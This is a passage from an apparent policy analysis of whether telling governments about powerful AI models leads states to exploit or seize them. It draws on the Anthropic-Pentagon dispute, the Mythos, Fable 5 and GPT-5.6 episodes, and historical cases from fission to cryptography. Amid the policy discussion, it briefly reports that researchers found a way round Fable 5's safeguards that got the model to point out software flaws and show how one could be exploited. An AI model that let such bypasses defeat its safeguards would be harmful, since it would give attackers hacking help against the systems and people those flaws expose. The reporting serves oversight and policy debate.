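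The majority also held that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not to punish it for its opinions. It held that prompt notice afterwards and a chance to reply satisfied due process. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

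Henderson has the better reading of the statute's purpose. Sabotage works because the victim doesn't know about it, and Anthropic had put its limits in a contract. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats that worried it. The majority's approach could also apply to almost any developer, because every frontier model has the traits that two judges raised at the May hearing. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

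Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It warned in its petition that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted it would probably agree to a rehearing. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. In the meantime, Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's own supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects its other business with federal agencies and military contractors.

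#### No safety notice was involved

The dispute grew out of a contract. The D.C. Circuit and Lin disagreed about much, but neither traced the dispute to a report about a dangerous capability. The department was already using Claude, and Anthropic's briefing on Mythos came in April, after the designation. The dispute shows that a government can try to coerce a developer without a notification law.

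But Anthropic kept both restrictions, and the department moved to competitors. MeriTalk reported Michael as saying that the move was about two-thirds complete by June. The department could credibly threaten exclusion because OpenAI and Google could supply something similar. The same threat would have been weak against the only company with a model like Quill, since the government would have deprived itself of that model. While defending the designation in court, the administration was also discussing with Anthropic how agencies could use Mythos.

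A notice could change which power the government chooses. If a report revealed an ability no competitor has, officials would have a reason to compel supply instead of banning the supplier, and the Defense Production Act would be the obvious tool. Reports about safeguards carry a different risk. Katsas supported his ruling with Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude to follow its principles. If Quill's developer told the government in detail which requests Quill refuses, officials could cite the report as evidence that the military cannot rely on Quill.

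### Britain's secret notices

British ministers have a more direct power than any in the American list, though over a narrower range of companies. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to stay able to help carry out surveillance warrants. That can include removing encryption it applied itself. A national security notice goes further and can require an operator to provide services that help an intelligence agency. A senior judge must approve either notice, and the recipient may not reveal it without permission.

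Parliament defined telecommunications operators broadly enough to cover many online services, including foreign ones with British users. A chatbot company that stores its users' conversations might qualify. If so, a technical capability notice could give investigators access to those conversations, but it would be poorly suited to obtaining the model's weights. A national security notice might oblige Quill's developer to run the model for an intelligence agency, although no public case has tested this.

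Apple's response to the best-known notice shows how a company can resist. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups. Later that month Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British customers rather than build a way around it. An AI developer could likewise withdraw a model from Britain, which would be a serious loss for British users but a modest one for most American developers.

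In 2024 Parliament gave ministers the power to require an operator to report planned product changes, such as stronger encryption, that would make it harder to help with warrants. The operator must report a reasonable time before it makes the change. The minister cannot veto the change under this provision, but gains time to issue a technical capability notice. If the operator asks for a review of that notice, it must not make changes that would reduce its ability to help until the review ends.

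The critics are right about this law's purpose. Parliament introduced the duty to preserve the state's access, not to protect the public from a dangerous product. A similar rule for AI would require Quill's developer to warn the government before teaching Quill to refuse an intelligence agency's requests.

### China's duty to help

China can compel AI companies to help the state without classifying them as telecommunications providers. Article 7 of its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they learn about it secret. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and security services. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when those agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation.

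Lawyers disagree about how far China's intelligence law goes. In 2018, lawyers for the telecoms company Huawei argued that it does not authorize officials to demand back doors in equipment, because the duty to help applies only "in accordance with law". The argument has some basis in the text, but a Chinese company would have to make it before courts that the Communist Party controls, about an order it may not be allowed to discuss. Chinese developers have no realistic equivalent to the two lawsuits that Anthropic brought against the American defence secretary, one of which it won.

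Beijing also steers companies without giving them orders or buying them outright. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which gave it the right to appoint one of three directors. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023. The state had not seized the company, but other founders could see the risk of criticizing regulators in public.

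The Chinese state can already require a developer's help, so a developer that reported Quill's abilities would give the security services no new authority over it. But they would learn from the report that the developer now had something worth asking for. Since 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their software products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, which suggests how quickly the security services might hear about Quill.

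## Mythos and Fable 5: what the US government did with early knowledge

The critics' fourth premise is that a government that controls a capability will exploit it more than restrain it. In 2026 the US government had the chance to do both with Anthropic's Mythos models, which find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human experts. Officials heard about the first, Mythos Preview, around the time of its limited launch in early April, and the NSA was soon using it. On 9 June Anthropic launched a newer model as Mythos 5 for vetted partners and as Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, for everyone. Three days later an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch both off.

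### Who heard about Mythos, and who got it

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to sell openly. The model had found thousands of major flaws in browsers, operating systems and other software, and 99% of them were still unfixed, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic gave the model to about 40 organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their own systems before hackers attacked them.

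The company also briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks, power companies and others defend their networks, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* reports that about a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed AI safety by phone with the heads of leading technology companies.

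Early use of Mythos suggests that a briefing is not enough to make a government exploit a model. Anthropic briefed both the Commerce Department and CISA, but only Commerce was among the first to use Mythos. Its testing body, CAISI, was reportedly evaluating the model by 21 April, when the NSA also had access but CISA still did not. Defense One (2026) reported in June that CISA had received the model about a week earlier, and that the White House had yet to set clear rules for using it.

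Critics could take this as support for the fourth premise, because a spy agency had the model within weeks while CISA, which protects civilian networks, waited about two months. But CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director had just told Congress that it was short of resources, so it may have been slow to obtain any new tool.

### Demand from the rest of the government

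Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cites two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos, even though its parent, the Department of Defense, had blacklisted Anthropic only weeks earlier. One of the sources said use of Mythos was spreading within the department.

Civilian agencies also wanted the model, mainly for defence, according to officials who spoke to reporters. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one said that the Department of Energy worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid. The Treasury, which was negotiating its own access, has similar worries about banks. A second official complained that Anthropic was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and that it was working. If that is right, Anthropic wanted some of the government's interest, because the briefings helped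 it repair relations after the Pentagon dispute.

By the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies and organizations. Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, cite a Wall Street Journal report that officials objected partly because they feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without hampering the government's own use.

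This is the clearest sign that officials put their own use first, since a company without Mythos could not use it to repair its software. But the claim comes from unnamed sources, and Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Officials also had a better reason for caution, because unauthorized users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. The opposition ended within weeks, when the administration approved a list of 111 further organizations, many of them abroad, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

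### What the NSA did with it

Around the time of Trump's June order, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive hacking and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the report said that the engineers adapt the model and support its use, and that the arrangement was exempt from the Pentagon's ban. The newspaper cited "people familiar with the arrangement", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The rationale was that America's adversaries would surely use such tools too.

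If the report is accurate, it is good evidence for the fourth premise. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public because of its offensive abilities, and within about two months an intelligence agency was using those abilities. The report mentions networks in China and Iran as possible targets but does not establish that the NSA has used Mythos against either country. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's engineers take part in live operations. In the Quill case, the harm came from an agency that kept flaws secret instead of getting them fixed, and there is no public evidence that the NSA has done this with flaws that Mythos found.

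The evidence for defensive use is somewhat better. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) recounts an official telling the Associated Press that intelligence agencies ran Mythos against their own classified networks and that it found weaknesses within hours. This was a red-team exercise, in which authorized staff attack a system to find its weak points. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, had earlier said the NSA's director told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites a US official as saying that Warner misunderstood.

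The government also wanted to make sure it could keep using such tools. Trump's 5 June memorandum on AI and national security, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. But the memorandum more likely resulted from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms than from the Mythos briefings.

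The NSA would probably have obtained Mythos even without the private briefings. Anthropic announced the model publicly in early April, and an official told Axios that every intelligence agency was already using the company's products. The briefings may have brought the NSA's access forward by a few weeks. They mattered less than Anthropic's decision to supply the model, because the NSA could not have bought it on the open market and there is no sign that anyone forced the company to provide it. Anthropic would have had to hide Mythos from everyone, including the organizations that used it to repair their systems, to keep it from the NSA for long.

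### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic told US officials several times that Fable 5 would come out on 9 June, and they did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

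The warning that led officials to act came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up during a White House call about something else, and officials urged him to tell Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Jassy may not have raised the issue entirely unprompted. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

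Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which said it would need a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States, and would face civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

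### The dispute over the order

Anthropic argued that the bypass was trivial. The bypass had let Fable 5 point out software flaws and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, including older and weaker ones, many found the same flaws and all could produce the same demonstration. The company added that nobody knows how to build safeguards that can't be bypassed, so recalling every model with a narrow bypass would stop all frontier releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that set out a fair and transparent process.

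Security specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it. Nearly 80 executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Officials justified the order by saying that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities and that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. Sacks said the administration had acted reluctantly, after Amodei refused its request to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A senior official spoke of the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. In Axios' *They screwed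 us* (2026), officials complained that the company had failed to honour the June order, while Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) also reports that he acknowledged other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, but said the rules did not require them to.

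Anthropic had the stronger technical argument. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that CAISI's researchers later tested both the original safeguards and an improved version, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgement is hard to reconcile with an emergency recall. The order makes more sense if officials had already lost confidence in how Anthropic chose its customers.

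### The list of Mythos customers

The administration had already approved the list of 111 organizations when Anthropic disclosed that about 50 more had access, according to a Washington Post story summarized in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026). The Post reported that Anthropic did not identify them for several days and that officials began to consider export controls. One organization with access was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecoms company soon after the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, the Post reported.

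Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* gives reason for caution about the Post's story, because the sources were anonymous and the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman. The story makes Amazon's warning look less decisive by describing a government that was already preparing to act. However, Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, had independently reported that suspected Chinese access helped motivate the order. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the bypass.

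If the Post is right, information that Anthropic disclosed about its customers, not about the model's abilities, contributed to the order. Officials used it to keep Mythos away from someone else. They were also angry that they had heard about the 50 organizations late and without names. That supports the late-surprise reply to the critics, because a complete list at the start might have led to a quiet objection to one company instead of a threat against the whole programme.

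The government would probably have issued the order even if Anthropic had never notified it about Fable 5. The model was on sale to the public, so Amazon could still have found the bypass and reported it. The April briefings may have had an indirect effect by leading officials to regard anything called Mythos as a weapon. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government first. But Anthropic had also described the dangers of Mythos publicly, so officials didn't need confidential information to choose that threshold.

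### How the models came back

The order also hurt the government. Some NSA analysts heard that they would lose Mythos 5, and the agency's red teams lost it because their permission came through Glasswing. A government determined to exploit the model would be unlikely to choose this result, but the loss probably wasn't deliberate, since Lutnick's order covered only foreign nationals and American analysts lost access as a side effect. The NSA may also have been able to keep using earlier versions under separate arrangements, according to Defense One.

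When the restrictions eased, government agencies regained access before the public did. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The administration lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating over Mythos access for its foreign partners. Officials interested only in defence might have restored access in the same order, starting with the companies that run critical networks.

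Lutnick attached conditions in his letter of 30 June, which Frenkel and Swanson describe. It says that Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests from programmers. In its own announcement, the company made four commitments:

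1. Before broad release, selected government agencies will get "expanded early access" to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's staff will work alongside the government's testers.
2. Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and will show them its reports on threats before publication.
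3. It will set up teams to work on "shared government priorities" and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
4. It will work with the government and other developers on a common, voluntary security standard.

The first commitment is early access, and the second is ordinary reporting. The third could develop into operational integration, depending on who sets the priorities. None of the four commitments involves transferring weights. The stated purpose of early access is to test models and safeguards, but the announcement contains no rule against using what the testers learn for other purposes.

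Part of the explanation is probably that the government used the ban to extract access. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of around $1 trillion, and investors would have worried about a government that could shut down its best products whenever it liked. But the company had already given officials early access to models for nearly two years, and Amodei had called for mandatory testing two days before the order, so some of the commitments were small concessions.

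The settlement may have more effect on other developers. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company come forward if it didn't want to. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the June order. Notification is still officially voluntary, but a company that skips it risks losing the right to sell its model to foreigners, and in practice perhaps to anyone. Here the threat of restrictions is leading companies to notify the government, which differs from the critics' prediction that notification will lead to a government takeover.

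### OpenAI gives notice first

GPT-5.6 is a better test than Fable 5 of what happens when a developer notifies the government, because OpenAI itself informed the government before the government acted. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch, according to a company statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

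OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. OpenAI didn't think the model was especially dangerous. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the most powerful version found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one, which left it below the critical level in OpenAI's safety rules, according to Fortune (2026). The company said it did not want such a process to become permanent.

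CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions. The government cleared the model for wide release, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released it on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

The government therefore responded to this notice by restricting the model's release for a short time. Its only reported use of the model was testing, and OpenAI kept control of everything except the choice of early customers. The notice probably caused the delay, since officials could not have asked OpenAI to hold back a model they hadn't heard of. If OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 without telling them, they might have left it alone, or they might have taken it away from people who were already using it, as they had done with Fable 5 two weeks earlier. In the second case, the 13-day delay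 was better for both OpenAI and its customers.

### British testers have to wait

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House said it wanted to make American systems secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

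Before Fable 5's launch, the British institute tested the safeguards in the same weeks as the US government. Under the new request, it would have to wait for the Americans to finish. This is a clear example of officials using early knowledge to gain an advantage. If Quill had found flaws in software that hospitals in both countries run, American hospitals could repair theirs while British ones stayed exposed without knowing it. But the stated aim is defensive, and the US government would get only a head start. Whether this becomes exploitation depends on how long the review takes and whether intelligence agencies may use the findings.

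### What a handful of cases can prove

All four episodes contain some use and some restraint.

| Case | How officials learned of the model | What the state gained | What it restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's briefings and public announcement | Tests of classified networks; reportedly, offensive hacking by the NSA | Opposed wider access in April |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's notice, then Amazon's warning | A promise of more early access to later models | Foreign access, which took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks |
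| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's preview | Testing by CAISI | Customers, for 13 days |
| New models in September | Before release | A chance to secure American systems first | Testing by Britain, until a US review |

The government did not take ownership of Anthropic or OpenAI in any of these episodes, and both companies kept their managers and their commercial rights to the models. The cases therefore do not support the fear that telling the government about powerful AI leads to nationalization. They do show that the government wants to use frontier models and to decide who else may have them, and that it can achieve much of both by asking the companies.

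Establishing whether notice caused any of this is much harder. The ideal test would compare what officials did with two similar models, only one of which the developer had reported confidentially, but no such pair exists. Anthropic publicized the dangers of Mythos within days of briefing the government, so officials might have been responding to the publicity. Agencies already had contracts for Claude, which gave them reasons to want the next version and contacts at Anthropic they could ask for it. The Pentagon dispute had also left some officials distrustful of the company and others eager to make peace with it.

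The four cases also aren't independent, and are closer to one long episode than to four separate tests. The same administration made every decision, three of the cases involve Anthropic, and the request to OpenAI came less than two weeks after the order on Fable 5.

A record like this can settle little, as some invented numbers show. Suppose critics expect a government that receives notice to exploit the model in 80% of cases and restrain it in 20%, while sceptics expect 40% and 60%. If Mythos Preview counts as exploitation, it favours the critics by two to one (80 to 40). If GPT-5.6 counts as restraint, it favours the sceptics by three to one (60 to 20). Fable 5 favours neither, because Anthropic's notice produced no reaction. Someone who started at 50% would then put the chance that the critics are right at 40%. But if the NSA would have obtained Mythos without a briefing, that case is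 no longer evidence for the critics, and the figure falls to 25%. If instead officials would have restricted GPT-5.6 without a preview, the figure rises to 67%. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on what the government would have done without notice, which nobody outside it knows.

The public record is also incomplete in ways that could mislead in both directions. Reporters heard about the NSA's hacking from anonymous sources, and they would not have heard about a more successful or better-guarded operation. But notices that officials read and file away don't make the news, so the known cases overrepresent dramatic responses of every kind.

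Developers may tell the government less as they learn from these cases. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the June order that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A developer that expects a ban may describe its next model's hacking ability in vaguer terms or put off mentioning it. Kessler's warning gives developers the opposite incentive, at least for models they want to sell. That incentive is much weaker for a model that a company uses only in-house, because there is no release to block.

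## What states did when told of earlier technologies

Older technologies show more clearly than Mythos or GPT-5.6 what a government would have done without notice, because archives have opened and sometimes more than one government received similar news. Scientists, inventors and companies have told states about nuclear fission, patentable inventions, encryption methods and software flaws. The results range from a state monopoly to almost no response.

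### Nuclear fission

By early 1939, physicists knew that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, and some saw that a chain of these splits might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, at first tried to have physicists withhold their results. According to a note in his papers at the UC San Diego Library, colleagues in America and England supported this plan in March 1939, but certain French laboratories did not, and it collapsed.

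Szilard then turned to the government and drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. Albert Einstein signed it, and the economist Alexander Sachs, a Roosevelt adviser, agreed to deliver it. The letter is dated 2 August, but the outbreak of war in Europe delayed its delivery, according to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*. Sachs saw the president on 11 October. The Library of Congress (2020) recounts that he read the letter aloud and stressed the danger of such research in German hands.

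Einstein warned that a single bomb carried by ship might destroy a whole port, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He asked for an official to keep in touch with the physicists, a secure supply of uranium ore, and money for experiments, possibly from private donors, but he did not ask the state to take over the research.

In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, dated 19 October 1939, Roosevelt said he had convened a board under the head of the Bureau of Standards, with members from the Army and Navy. In November the board recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments. But it approved only $6,000 for Szilard's materials, and officials' scepticism delayed the work for two years, according to *Einstein to Roosevelt, August 2, 1939* (2015). When Sachs sent the president further information from Einstein in March 1940, Roosevelt arranged another meeting.

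British findings had more effect. In spring 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need pounds, not tons, of a rare form of uranium. A British committee called MAUD concluded in July 1941 that about 25 pounds would be enough, that an aircraft could carry the bomb, and that the first could be ready by the end of 1943. Even then, the United States nearly failed to use the findings. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, flew there that August to learn why nobody had responded. He found that Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, had locked the British papers in his safe.

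Oliphant took the findings directly to leading American scientists. According to The Spokesman-Review, Roosevelt approved a plan to build a bomb on 9 October 1941. Large-scale work began in December, and the Army took it over in 1942 as the Manhattan Project.

#### Was the letter necessary?

The United States would almost certainly have started a bomb programme without Einstein's letter. The letter led directly to the first government committee, and the Nuclear Museum calls it "vital", but the government would have learned about fission anyway. Scientific journals and newspapers reported the discovery from early 1939, and the physicist Enrico Fermi briefed the Navy that March. Britain also had good reason to share its findings with the United States, because it needed American help.

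The letter may have saved some months, because the committee paid for early reactor experiments. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later, just before Japan surrendered. If the project had started a few months later, the war might have ended before the bomb was ready.

Germany's experience shows that a government told about a powerful technology may still fail to develop it. Two Hamburg chemists, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German war ministry about nuclear explosives in April 1939, almost six months before Sachs saw Roosevelt. The German army took control of the research that autumn. In early 1942 it concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war, and German scientists never got close to building one.

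The American government responded far more strongly to the MAUD report, which contained numbers, than to Einstein's letter. Einstein could not give Roosevelt a weight, a cost or a date. The MAUD report estimated all three, and within months the United States had a serious programme. This fits the critics' second premise, that knowledge raises a government's estimate of what a technology is worth. A report that gives Quill's success rate against hospital networks would resemble the MAUD report more than Einstein's letter.

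The scientists who alerted the government also lost influence over what it did. Officials refused Einstein a security clearance in July 1940. Szilard had originally worried about a German bomb, but by 1945 he feared that the United States would use its own, and he drafted a petition that circulated among the project's scientists.

#### The monopoly of 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new federal commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and almost every plant that could produce it. Information about atomic weapons became secret as soon as anyone worked it out, even a private citizen with no government contract. Anyone who invented something useful for making such weapons had to describe it to the commission, directly or in a patent application.

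The federal monopoly on nuclear technology was probably the most complete state control of a technology in American history, and it included a notification duty. But Congress created the duty and the monopoly together, so the duty cannot have caused the monopoly. The government also had little to seize, because it had spent about $2 billion building an industry that hardly existed before. Private investors, by contrast, have paid for frontier AI. Congress later relaxed the monopoly, letting companies own reactors from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964.

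### Secret patents

The United States still learns of new inventions through the patent system, which passes sensitive applications to defence agencies that can ask for secrecy orders. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) quotes a former commissioner of patents who said that screening these applications involves only a few dozen of the Patent Office's about 10,000 employees.

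The Patent Office's figures appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Of these, on private inventors | Orders lifted | In effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

The office receives about 600,000 applications a year, so even in 2024 it barred disclosure of only about one in 1,700. But these orders tend to last, and in 2024 the office lifted fewer than 1% of those in effect at the start of the year.

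Most orders cover inventions that the government helped to develop, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), and officials would have known about many of these without an application. Notice most clearly made a difference in the orders on private inventors, known as "John Doe" orders, which account for 76 of the 674 new orders over the five years, or about one in nine. The count of zero John Doe orders for 2024 is odd, since total orders nearly tripled that year, and may reflect a change in how the office counts.

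The Navy and Air Force requested most of the new orders in 2024. The reason for the sudden rise is unclear because the current criteria are secret. The largest group, 145 orders, concerned technical data already under export controls. These orders restrict what inventors can publish or send abroad, but don't by themselves mean that the government uses the invention.

War sharply increases the number of secrecy orders. The encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act* reports that the government lifted 6,575 wartime orders after 1945. By 1951, with the Cold War under way, almost 2,400 were in force.

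### Cryptography papers

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied through an affiliated foundation for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to describe the device's principles to anyone but federal agents, or he would risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that the office did not justify the order or say how long it would last. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order over a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. Both cases caused a public outcry, and the government lifted both orders before the end of 1978.

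The NSA, which wanted to stop foreign governments from learning better encryption, also heard about new research through grant applications. From 1977, the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, sent the NSA cryptography proposals for comment. In summer 1980 the NSA's director objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA encryption method. He thought publishing the results would seriously harm national security and suggested that the two apply to the NSA for money instead.

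This was an attempt at appropriation, since an intelligence agency has much more say over research it pays for. It failed because the researchers could get funds from the National Science Foundation, which supported both projects. The foundation did require Adleman to hold back any results that might need classification while officials reviewed them, for up to 60 days. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that wording and negotiated its own.

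A study group that included the NSA's general counsel then designed a voluntary system for reviewing papers. It rejected a compulsory system, partly because its members, who had no security clearances, couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. Under the voluntary system, authors sent papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The NSA could ask for changes or a delay, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors could ignore both the NSA's requests and the committee's advice.

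By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, both of which it settled to the authors' satisfaction. Without these reviews, the NSA would have read the same papers a few months later in journals. It might have seen some just as early, because MIT already sent the agency its cryptography results when it sent them to other specialists for comment.

The low number of objections is encouraging, but it covers only authors who chose to take part and doesn't show how the NSA would have treated a dramatic breakthrough. Wallerstein reports that the agency's greatest worry was missing a "blockbuster" paper. The field was also unusually easy to supervise, with a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year.

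Davida, a member of the study group, dissented because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. It never did, although the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes continuing conflict over export controls and the NSA's review of conference material. The government relaxed most of its export controls on encryption in 2000, and strong encryption now protects ordinary messages and payments around the world.

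Strong encryption had a considerable effect on state power, and governments failed to keep it to themselves. This history contradicts a common claim about powerful technologies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), for example, argues that AI is coming under government authority "like every dual-use technology that has altered the calculus of state power".

### China's rule on software flaws

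Spy agencies value software flaws that the maker hasn't yet fixed. Since September 2021, China has required all companies doing business there to report such flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not release code that shows how to exploit it.

In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the US think tank Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced where the reports go. The industry ministry must share them with the police ministry and the national computer emergency team. The emergency team has its own database, through which it shares reports with partner organizations so that they can protect their customers. One partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Another is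 a military contractor with links to the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer. A company's report can therefore reach intelligence officers through two bodies whose official task is defence.

Cary and Del Rosso establish this route from regulations and membership lists. They do not trace any particular flaw from a company's report to an attack, and they couldn't determine which users of the ministry's database can read which reports.

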